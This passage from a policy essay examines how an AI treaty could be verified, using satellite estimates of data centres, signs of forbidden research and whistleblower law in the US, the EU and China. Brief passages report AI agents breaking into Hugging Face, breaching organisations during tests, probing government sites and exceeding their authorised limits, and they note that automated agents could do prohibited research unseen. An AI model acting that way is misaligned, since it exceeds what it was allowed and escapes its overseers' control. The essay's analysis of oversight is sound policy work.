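1. In 1986 an American, Bradley Hahn, published estimates of China's arsenal in the magazine *Navy International*.
2. A Hong Kong magazine apparently copied them in 1995 with small changes.
3. A mathematics professor summarised the Hong Kong article in an online discussion and mistakenly said that its numbers came from a leaked Chinese military document.
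4. An anonymous participant added a list of nuclear factories, much of it wrong, and the text later circulated as an essay by a student in Singapore.
5. Chinese bloggers discussed the essay, and Karber cited the bloggers.

The apparently separate Chinese sources therefore all traced back to a single 25-year-old American estimate, much as ten anonymous letters may come from one person. Lewis is openly scornful of Karber in his article, but readers can repeat Lewis's plutonium calculation and read the Hong Kong article, which Kulacki put online.

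The same newspaper ran both the tunnel and Yumen stories, so readers could not tell from press coverage which was sound. An inspectorate could do better by requiring analysts to show where each figure came from and asking a second team to try to prove them wrong. It would also need to judge each claim separately, since the students were right about the tunnels.

### Forgeries, decoys and people at risk

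A government or a prankster could fool public observers with a forged picture. In November 2014 Russian state television showed what it called a satellite image of a fighter jet attacking Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine. Online investigators quickly found that somebody had assembled it from older pictures. Satellite images are easier to check than most evidence because an analyst can buy a picture of the same place from another company or look through archived images, whereas a phone photograph may be the only one of its subject. The Princeton report also warns that somebody could plant misleading data for machine-learning systems that search large collections of images.

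Governments also hide what they know satellites can see. A radar satellite took an image through one of the domes at Yumen in July 2021, but the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* reports that little was clearly visible apart from the frame of an airlock. In earlier decades China dug shallow silos as decoys. Publishing a method makes evasion easier, but if analysts kept their methods secret, nobody could check their work. Once Lewis and Eveleth had explained that they recognised silos by their shelters, China could in principle have used a different shelter, or put the same one over something harmless.

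Coverage of countries is very uneven. Analysts tend to look at the countries that already worry the United States and its allies, a habit the Princeton report calls the "selective gaze". When they suspect a country, they buy images of it, which lead to news stories and calls for an investigation, and the investigation raises new questions about the same country. Commercial incentives reinforce this, since governments are often the largest buyers of images and the companies that sell them vet their other customers. The United Nations trains people from developing countries to use satellite data for economic development, but the responsible office has no mandate to train them in security monitoring. An inspectorate could partly correct the imbalance by setting aside a share of its budget for sites chosen at random in every member state.

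Analysts have no legal duty to protect the people their work exposes. Karber's team used personal connections in China to obtain a 400-page manual normally available only to military personnel. Whoever supplied it may have taken a serious risk for a student project that could not offer asylum or secrecy. People who never meant to inform on anyone can also be at risk, such as a villager who posts a holiday photograph with a missile launcher in the background. Human rights investigators have begun to agree on principles for using such material, but nuclear analysts have not settled theirs. An inspectorate that used public analysis could at least require analysts to blur faces and remove names before passing anything on.

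### Measuring AI data centres from above

The same method works fairly well for data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, runs a public database of the largest ones. It usually learns about a site from company announcements, news or social media, then searches for the exact location. For example, after the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County and recognised buildings like ones they had seen in Indiana.

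Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment is the most informative, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and compare them with manufacturers' specifications. They then calculate

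IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead accounts for heat from other equipment. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, gives the number of chips. If the type of chip is unknown, they infer it from what the owner was buying shortly before the site opened.

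Observers can check estimates from satellite images against public records. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat. The water flow listed in a permit document implies about 212 MW. In the United States, air-quality permits also list backup generators and their capacity, although the generators at the largest sites increasingly cover only part of the site's power demand.

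Epoch AI says that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 100 MW therefore means the site probably has between about 71 and 140 MW. This is accurate enough to tell whether a country has built a giant data centre, but not to check compliance with a precise limit. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model for cooling towers gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The error arose because the equipment was a different kind of cooler. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

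Epoch AI's *Data centers* database now covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that the database included 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage is uneven and favours the United States, where most of the sites are, because public permits and a free press make a country easier to map than its rivals.

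Public observers can also monitor data centres in China, though this is harder. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. The researchers judged buildings to be in use from coloured smears in the images, which showed that the cooling fans were turning, and in one case also from cars parked outside. For another building they relied on a local government notice. They estimate that the site has 170 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. That is between 5 and 6 per cent of their current figure for Colossus 2.

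Huawei wasn't hiding this site, and work on it started after an official ceremony. A government building a secret data centre would hold no ceremony and publish no notices, but it would still need land, power lines and a way to remove heat. Analysts sometimes find data centres they weren't looking for. Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft data centres while studying a Meta site in Ohio. But its researchers say they probably miss many sites below 100 MW. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of chips. A government could copy that design or spread its chips over many small sites. Analysts would have a reasonable chance of finding a large undeclared data centre, but nobody has measured that chance.

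Satellite pictures can't show what the computers are doing. A cluster gives off heat whether it is serving customers or running automated AI research that a treaty forbids. Epoch AI often doesn't know which company is using a site, because AI developers rent capacity under secret contracts. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, a research project with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s would use about 2 MW. If it moved into a declared 170 MW site, the change in power use would be far smaller than the error in the estimate.

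Job advertisements and scientific papers provide more direct evidence of research, but a laboratory that wants to hide its work can stop publishing and recruit privately. To find out what a particular group is working on, an inspectorate would need access to the group's computers or a report from someone who works there.

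## A duty to report for AI researchers in open societies

A treaty duty to report should have its best chance of working in an open society, where a laboratory employee can hire a lawyer, call a newspaper or sue her employer, and a judge may side with her against the government. It would still depend on researchers recognising forbidden AI work. It would also need new legislation, because the laws that protect AI whistleblowers today were not designed for reports to an international inspectorate.

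### What researchers would have to report

Article X of MIRI's draft treaty protects voluntary reports of violations but does not require them. A duty to report could cover the same acts. The article's examples are concealed chips, undeclared data centres, prohibited training or research, evasion of verification, and false declarations.

Some of these rules set numerical limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anyone would own that many by accident. The draft would also forbid training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. A technician can count chips, and an engineer with access to the logs can usually work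 out how much computing a run has used.

The limits on research are much less exact. Article VIII restricts four kinds:

- improvements in training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or to get round the limits on computing
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

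The treaty's agency would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the agency, and stop prohibited research. A researcher might therefore need to know how a project was classified and whether the authorities knew about it. The ban on assisting prohibited research would cover funding, hosting and supervising it, so an accountant or a data-centre manager could also have something to report.

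Article VIII restricts research according to what the results would do, so a company would break the same rule whether its staff or its AI systems improved the training method.

### Why it is harder to recognise than a warhead

A violation in AI research can be harder to recognize than a nuclear warhead in a country that has promised to have none, because a researcher who sees a colleague's experiment has to judge what the result will be good for. The draft permits work on applications such as medical diagnosis, provided that it doesn't advance general capabilities towards superintelligence. But a method that reduces the compute needed to train a diagnostic model may work just as well for a general one, and nobody may know that until the experiment is over.

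The experiments can also be small. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach the amount of computation that needs approval. A team could start a new experiment every week for a year, stay below that amount each time, and still discover a training method that the treaty prohibits. An engineer who saw one of the experiments would have no reason to object to it unless she knew how the results fit together.

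Automation makes recognition harder still. AI agents can do much of their research through inference (running finished models), the same kind of computing that serves ordinary customers. MIRI's team thinks it is much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. Agents might also complete hundreds of experiments overnight that no employee reads, so a violation could go unnoticed for a while.

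The draft partly provides for this. Each government would set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, and would share the reports with the agency. That would help an honest laboratory that found something forbidden in its agents' results, but a dishonest one could keep the discovery to itself.

Few people would need to learn about the duty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total, and that around 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. An inspectorate could train all the researchers and write to all the conference attendees. If the duty also covered companies that make AI chips and chipmaking equipment, it would apply to about a million employees, most of whom would never see anything relevant.

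### Signs that an engineer could check

Like Melman's inspectorate, an AI inspectorate could publish signs of forbidden work, limited to things that staff can see without having to predict where the research will lead. The list might include:

- more than 16 H100s or equivalent chips at an address missing from the treaty's register
- fast network cables where the company has declared slow ones, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links between chips than inference does
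- AI agents that can change training code and start new runs without a person's approval
- a long series of training runs just below the approval level, all feeding into one comparison
- tests of general ability in a project that the company has declared as medical or industrial
- instructions to rename computing jobs, delete logs or keep a second set of records

These signs vary in strength. A university might run a long series of small experiments for innocent reasons, and a medical project might test general ability to check that its model hasn't got worse. Undeclared chips and falsified records are much harder to explain innocently. A treaty could limit the duty to those two signs and give people a protected right to report the rest. That would prevent many reports people might otherwise send just to be safe.

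Under the draft, the agency's Research Controls division would answer questions from researchers who were still unsure what the treaty restricts. The division would have to accept anonymous questions, because an engineer who asks whether a certain kind of experiment is legal may reveal that her employer is running one.

Publishing the list would show violators what to hide, but they would have to hide it from the people who install the chips and maintain the software, which is harder than hiding it from a satellite.

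### What the law protects now

The main laws that protect AI whistleblowers give employees a right to speak but do not oblige any individual to report. Companies have the duty to report safety incidents. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or certain colleagues who can investigate |
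| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | Suspected breaches of the law | Government agencies, managers, or colleagues who can investigate |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees and some contractors | Suspected breaches of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and American public bodies |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors, suppliers' staff and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities, EU bodies and, in some cases, the public |
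| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, serious dangers that a company fails to deal with, and security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |

Of the American laws in force, only SB 53 was written for AI companies, and it protects few of their staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who maintains servers probably doesn't qualify, although she may be the first to see chips that shouldn't be there. The danger must also be extreme, since SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

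SB 53 also applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit a hundred times lower. A small firm that only did research on other companies' models could break the treaty without being covered by SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, also uses the 10^26 threshold, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

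Most other AI employees in California have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects only people who report illegal activity (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). This is a serious gap when the dangerous activity is legal, as automated AI research currently is. New York's law is better in this respect because it also covers dangers to the public.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would close the gap nationwide. It would protect employees who reasonably believed they were reporting a violation, even if they were wrong, and stop companies from using contracts to make them give up their rights. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that support it, but the bill has been pending since May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech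 Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

If Congress turned a treaty's bans into federal law, this bill would automatically protect people who reported breaches to American regulators. It would not protect people who reported them to the treaty's inspectorate, because the bill's list of recipients includes no international body. The lists in the California and New York laws don't include one either.

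European law comes closest. Since November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, has run an online channel that accepts anonymous reports. The Whistleblower Directive protects people who report to EU bodies as well as national ones, so an engineer in Paris can lawfully take a complaint beyond her own government. She may also go public if the authorities don't act in time or the danger is imminent. These rules are a useful precedent for an inspectorate, although the EU has courts and a common body of law that a new treaty agency would lack. The AI Act exempts systems built solely for military purposes or for scientific research, so a purely internal research project might not breach it.

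Legislators have had mixed success in going further. A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the state senate after the White House opposed it. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that a draft federal framework released in June would have established whistleblower protections. The framework was later split into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the frontier safety bill would have replaced state laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. A rewritten version would let stronger state laws stand.

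That rewritten bill could matter to AI researchers even if it never mentions whistleblowers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that it would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, or largely automated AI research. A company that hid such work from auditors might then be breaking federal law, and existing laws would protect many of the employees who reported it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, so employees would at least have a specialist agency to tell.

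### An engineer finds an undeclared cluster

Imagine an engineer who maintains servers for a large AI company in California. She finds 400 H100s in a rented building, and none of them appear in the company's records. They are running AI agents that design and test new training methods. By the figures in MIRI's draft, training becomes illegal at 10^24 operations, which 400 chips could carry out in about 29 days.

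Today the company may not have broken any law. SB 53 does, however, forbid developers to make misleading statements about catastrophic risks. If the company had misled the public about how it uses its models internally, California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer when she told the state. Otherwise she would have little legal protection.

Now suppose a treaty bans the research and Congress has made the ban federal law but has not changed the whistleblower laws. The engineer can safely tell American officials, which may be enough if the company is cheating without the government's knowledge. She still has no protection if she writes to the inspectorate. A treaty duty to report would require her to do that, so the treaty would have to remove several legal obstacles.

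The first concerns trade secrets. Federal law gives her immunity if she reveals a secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime, but that immunity doesn't cover telling a foreign inspector. American export rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, which requires a licence. Congress would need to make exceptions to both. It could keep them narrow by excluding code and models, as Baker and colleagues propose for their private interviews.

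Confidentiality agreements are easier to deal with. In 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign broad promises not to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned. It soon apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but Bullock and Arnold note that other companies could try the same. Both the federal bill and MIRI's draft would make such terms unenforceable against protected reports. A right to report is enough to achieve this, so a duty would add little.

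Losing her equity could cost the engineer more than losing her job. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The federal bill would give a wrongly dismissed employee twice her lost pay. Suppose the engineer earns $557,000 a year, the median Ganz and Koch cite for engineers at Anthropic, and half of it is equity. If a court counted only her salary as lost pay, she would receive $557,000 for a year out of work, the same amount she would have earned by keeping her job. To recover any forfeited equity, she would have to persuade the court to award it as damages or another remedy.

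MIRI's draft is somewhat clearer, since it counts "loss of benefits" as retaliation. But no rule against retaliation would cover the money an engineer might lose because of her own report. If the report is true, the company could lose its cluster, its customers and much of its value. If she held $2 million in shares and the price fell by 30 per cent, she would lose $600,000. A reward could make up for this, though MIRI's team warns that rewards may look like paying citizens to defect on their own countries.

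### If her government has classified the project

The engineer's position is worst if the cluster belongs to a secret government project. Under the Espionage Act, she could go to prison for up to ten years for giving defence secrets to someone not entitled to them. The U.S. Senate bill wouldn't protect her, because it covers only a "lawful act". She could lawfully approach an inspector general or, if she followed the proper procedure, the intelligence committees in Congress. That might stop a project that an agency had hidden from Congress, but not one that the committees had approved.

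Her employer might also dismiss her because an official told it to. The Congressional Record's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* contains a House bill meant to protect contractors' staff when a federal employee orders the reprisal. The bill addresses an important weakness, but it wouldn't make it lawful to disclose secrets to an inspectorate.

A treaty could even accidentally make it a crime to report violations. The commentary on MIRI's draft cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for controlling AI research. Under that act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even in a private laboratory. If the United States treated prohibited AI research the same way, everything the engineer saw in the rented building would be secret by default, and she might commit a crime by describing it to the inspectors.

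To protect researchers who report violations, the treaty would need to override secrecy laws, as the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention would. Congress would have to write the same rule into the espionage laws, or prosecutors could ignore it. In an open society, a researcher charged for reporting would have a fair chance of seeing the rule enforced, since a judge could dismiss the charges and newspapers could follow the trial. But Israel also had independent courts and a lively press when it imprisoned Vanunu, and he was still held in solitary confinement.

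Her risk would also depend on who read her report. Under the 2025 version of MIRI's draft, the agency would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Details about the building might identify her to her own government even without her name. China would receive a description of a secret American project, which a jury might find hard to distinguish from spying. The draft would suit American informants better if inspectors checked their reports before any government saw them.

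### What two open letters show

Some employees of AI companies have been willing to criticise their industry. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

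About 24 per cent of the early signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter, withheld their names, compared with 46 per cent for the 2024 letter. One likely reason is that Anthropic's chief executive signed the 2026 letter, so its employees had little reason to fear punishment for agreeing with him. The 2024 letter had too few signatories for a firm comparison, but the pattern suggests that people's willingness to speak openly depends heavily on what their employer thinks. An engineer who reported a secret cluster would know that her employer opposed the disclosure.

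Signing a letter is also very different from reporting an employer. The signatories of the two letters didn't accuse a named company of breaking the law or tell inspectors where to look. They also acted together, whereas the engineer would act alone and might destroy the value of her colleagues' shares. The letters show that many people in the industry are worried about where it is going, which should make them more sympathetic to a treaty, but they don't show how many would report a violation. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign away his right to speak is better evidence, because he was prepared to lose a fortune for it, but he is one man and had already decided to leave.

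Employees who object from inside a company may have trouble proving that it retaliated against them. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The federal bill would help in such cases by adopting a rule from aviation law. An employee would have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

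### Who revealed the AI incidents of 2026

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 so far provide little evidence that insiders speak up. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company announced the attack itself on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

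In two other cases the company reported the incident itself. At the end of July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). That same month, the *Wall Street Journal* was the first to report that OpenAI had shelved a new model after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

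The public record does not show an employee going to the authorities first in any of these four cases. Insiders may still have played a part, for example by pressing their managers to disclose or by talking to reporters. More may come out in 2027, when Democrats will control both houses of Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, the party plans to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

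The companies also had reasons to come forward that a treaty violator would not have. Three of the incidents affected outsiders, who could have discovered them and gone public. They were accidents, so a company could admit to them and still present itself as responsible. The 400 chips in the rented building affect no outsider who might notice them, and a company that hid them deliberately would have no reason to disclose them. An inspectorate would probably hear about them only from someone like the engineer.

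## A duty to report for AI researchers in closed societies

If the state was behind the project, an engineer in a closed society who found the same undeclared chips as the engineer in California could not count on help from a lawyer, a court or a newspaper. Arms control writers were thinking of the Soviet Union when they first argued about whether anyone in her position would report a violation.

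### Whether autocracy makes people more willing

Melman judged that Soviet citizens could criticise their government only to a limited degree at best. While that remained true, inspection there would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectorate's own monitoring. But he thought inspectors who lived in the country and kept asking for help might gradually make people feel able to give it.

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool was more hopeful. In an essay for Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), he argued that Soviet citizens might cooperate with foreign inspectors at least as readily as people in a free country. Some Russians called the government "they", criticised it when no third person was listening, and pushed unsigned notes into visitors' hands. Pool considered such people alienated, meaning they loved their country but distrusted the people running it. They could therefore report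 the government without feeling they were betraying Russia.

Portnoy cited Pool and Bowen for the claim that an autocracy may produce many more reporters than the West, but he left out Pool's condition that this held only "in the absence of vigorous terror". The condition matters because the government can choose to use terror. Pool thought the Soviet government could isolate inspectors only through a kind of terror that would remind its people how little it trusted them. But a government building a secret weapon might accept that, and it would only have to frighten the people who knew about the programme.

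Those people are also unlikely to be typical. The Russians who sought out foreign visitors were probably unusually dissatisfied, while the security service chose the staff of secret institutes for their reliability. For fourteen years, no senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme told the outside world about it. This is strong evidence against Pool and Bowen, although the programme's staff had no inspectorate to tell.

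Pool's stronger argument was that some officials might take their government at its word. In 1959 an American exhibition in Moscow displayed the consumer goods that Americans could buy. Soviet propagandists replied that Soviet citizens had the same things, which encouraged people to expect them. Pool thought inspection could trap the regime in a similar way. If Soviet leaders regularly told people to help the inspectors, and made this a legal duty, some technicians would not realise it was just for show. Pool admitted that this picture of the future was far-fetched.

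### Khrushchev's offer

In September 1960, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, Khrushchev offered to sign an agreement on citizen reporting, which seemed to bring such reporting closer.

His other statements from those weeks suggest the offer had conditions. FAS's *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960) reports that he interrupted the British prime minister to shout that the Soviet Union would accept "any form of controls" if the West accepted its disarmament proposals. The first stage of those proposals would have abolished all means of delivering nuclear weapons. The West would therefore have had to agree to give up its bombers and missiles before learning what controls he had in mind.

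Soviet negotiators were much less generous about inspections they might soon have had to allow. The Kremlin said at one point in the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban that it would never let foreigners prowl around its territory, according to TIME's *Inspection*. In July 1960 it offered three on-site inspections a year, when the United States had suggested 20. In September the Soviet bloc also refused the safeguards the IAEA wanted to attach to nuclear material for peaceful use.

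Khrushchev also wanted to replace the UN secretary-general with a three-person executive, because he thought no single person could have the trust of every group of states. If the same executive had overseen disarmament, a Soviet appointee might have had a say in what happened to reports about the Soviet Union. His reply is therefore weak evidence that a closed society would accept citizen reporting. But negotiators apparently never proposed the idea to his government, and Portnoy reasonably says that proposing it may be the only accurate way to find out.

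### Rotblat's choice for Iraq

Rotblat used Saddam Hussein's Iraq to argue that citizen reporting might work even in undemocratic countries, where he knew most people expected it to fail. He imagined that nearly every other country had signed a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons and required citizens to report violations. If Iraq refused to join, the others would conclude that it wanted a bomb, and would impose sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, where Iraqis could report violations more easily.

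A government can join a treaty and cheat anyway, as Iraq did. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections, yet it ran a large secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The highest-ranking insider to reveal more was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen weapons programmes. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 and talked to the inspectors. He returned to Iraq the following February after being promised a pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days.

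Inspectors later tried something close to what Rotblat had in mind. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave them the right to interview Iraqis in private, and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council the following March that only 10 of the 38 people asked had agreed to a private interview on his terms. He thought it was hard to rule out pressure on anyone interviewed inside Iraq. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so many of those who refused may have had no violation to reveal. Frightened people may keep quiet whether or not their government is cheating, so their silence is hard to interpret.

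Rotblat's argument also assumes that the treaty can go ahead without the country that refuses it. The rest of the world could isolate Iraq. But if China refused to restrict AI research, the United States would probably refuse too, and the treaty would not go ahead.

### What a Chinese informant would face

China matters more to an AI agreement than any other closed society because it has the strongest AI developers outside the United States. Chinese law already includes a duty to report, but to the state. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, anyone who discovers espionage must promptly inform the authorities. If an engineer wrote to a foreign inspectorate about a secret project, a colleague who found out could be legally required to report the engineer.

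The law's broad definition of espionage covers state secrets as well as other documents and data that bear on national security or interests, and the foreign organisation that receives them need not be an intelligence service. Rules from 2017, written for an earlier version of the law, treat an organisation's branch in China like the organisation itself, so the engineer might gain no legal protection by going to an office in Beijing. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, lets officials classify scientific and technical matters. Under the criminal code, giving secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, and the gravest cases can carry the death penalty.

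If China signed a treaty, it could exempt reports to the inspectorate from these laws. Congress would have to amend American laws in the same way. But an American informant could ask an independent judge to enforce the exemption, while Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so the Chinese engineer would have to rely on the goodwill of the government she had accused.

China also pays people to inform the state. Under rules the Ministry of State Security issued in 2022, a tip about a threat to national security can earn more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The market regulator can pay up to a million yuan for a tip about serious corporate wrongdoing, and its 2021 rules allow higher rewards for insiders. If Chinese leaders wanted to keep an AI treaty, they could use the same system against companies that were cheating without their knowledge. It might work better than American whistleblower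 law, which often offers no reward. But it wouldn't expose a violation the leaders had ordered.

Chinese AI researchers may also find it hard to report from abroad. People in classified posts need permission to leave the country, and remain under restrictions for a time after they change jobs. Some researchers without such posts seem to face limits too. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. *The Information* reported that the AI developer DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel, and that its parent company was holding some of their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the limits may have been meant to protect trade secrets. Still, they make it less likely that a researcher with something to report will be abroad, as the Soviet scientist Pasechnik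 was when he defected.

### The allegations about Huawei's Pangu model

Chinese insiders sometimes accuse their employers in public. In July 2025, someone who claimed to work for Huawei posted a long account on GitHub, an American code-sharing platform. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) summarises it in English. The author alleged that a Huawei team had repeatedly taken models from competitors Alibaba and DeepSeek and presented them as Huawei's own Pangu models. The author also said colleagues had told them that the team deliberately trained one model on poor data to hide its origin.

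Outsiders could partly check the story because Huawei had published one of the models. A group called HonestAGI compared that model's parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, with those of an Alibaba model and found a correlation of 0.927. Similar models usually score no more than 0.7. Huawei said it had used open-source code, as is common in the industry, but denied building its model by further training someone else's. The correlation doesn't prove who wrote the account or that the rest of it is true.

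If the author was genuine, the post shows that somebody inside a company close to the Chinese state was willing to publish detailed technical accusations where foreigners could read them. But the author accused a team inside the company of copying, not the government of breaking a treaty. The author could also claim to be patriotic, having praised another team for training large models from scratch on Huawei's own chips and expressed hope that those chips would one day match Nvidia's. Exposing a secret government project to foreign inspectors would be far more dangerous and much harder to present as patriotic. The inspectors would also have no published model to compare with the accusation.

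The military surgeon Jiang Yanyong came closer to reporting on the state itself. In April 2003 he wrote to two Chinese-language television stations that Beijing had far more cases of the lung disease SARS than the health minister had admitted. Neither broadcast the letter, but it reached the foreign press. Within two weeks the leadership had dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing. Jiang was a respected Party member in his seventies, and hiding an epidemic had become embarrassing for the government. The authorities detained him for several weeks the following year, after he asked them to reconsider their verdict on the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

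### How far apart two countries could be

The formula from the earlier section on numbers shows how much willingness to report matters. Suppose 200 people know about a violation and each decides independently whether to report it. The reporting rates below are assumptions. The third column uses the earlier rule for when a government gains from cheating. The last column shows how likely other countries should think a violation is if no report arrives, assuming they initially put the chance at 20 per cent.

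| Assumed chance that each person reports | Chance of at least one report | Harm from exposure needed to deter cheating | Suspicion that remains if nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (open society) | 87% | 0.15 times the gain | 3% |
| 1 in 2,000 (closed society) | 10% | 9.5 times the gain | 18% |
| 3 in 1,000 (closed society with better protection) | 45% | 1.2 times the gain | 12% |

At the closed society's rate, about 4,000 people would have to know about the violation to give the same 87 per cent chance of a report as 200 people in the open one. The last column shows that an absence of reports is fairly good evidence of compliance in an open society but almost no evidence in a closed one. A closed state that kept the treaty would find it hard to prove this, because other countries would expect no reports whether or not it complied.

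The real gap may be smaller, because a one in 100 chance that each person reports is probably too high for a classified American project, whose staff could go to prison for reporting it. If the chance is one in 500, the chance of at least one report from 200 people is 33 per cent. Better protection in the closed society may also achieve less than the table suggests. If there is an even chance that the government has picked 200 people who will never talk, better protection raises the chance of a report from about 5 to 23 per cent, instead of from 10 to 45 per cent.

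### Whether either side would sign

An American president could object that the treaty would probably expose a secret American project but miss a Chinese one. If the president means to keep the treaty, the risk of exposure doesn't matter much, because there would be no American violation to report. The serious concern is that China could cheat with little risk. American newspapers and congressional committees would watch American laboratories even without a treaty, so a reporting clause would add less scrutiny in the United States than in China.

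For the same reason, Chinese leaders could say that they would give up more under the clause. It would give foreign inspectors private access to Chinese citizens, and might encourage people to report on other subjects. For this reason, Pool expected the Kremlin to treat friendly contact with foreigners as subversion. He also thought a closed society could use its secrecy to prepare an attack. This gives other countries a good reason to insist on more openness, but also explains why the society's rulers value secrecy.

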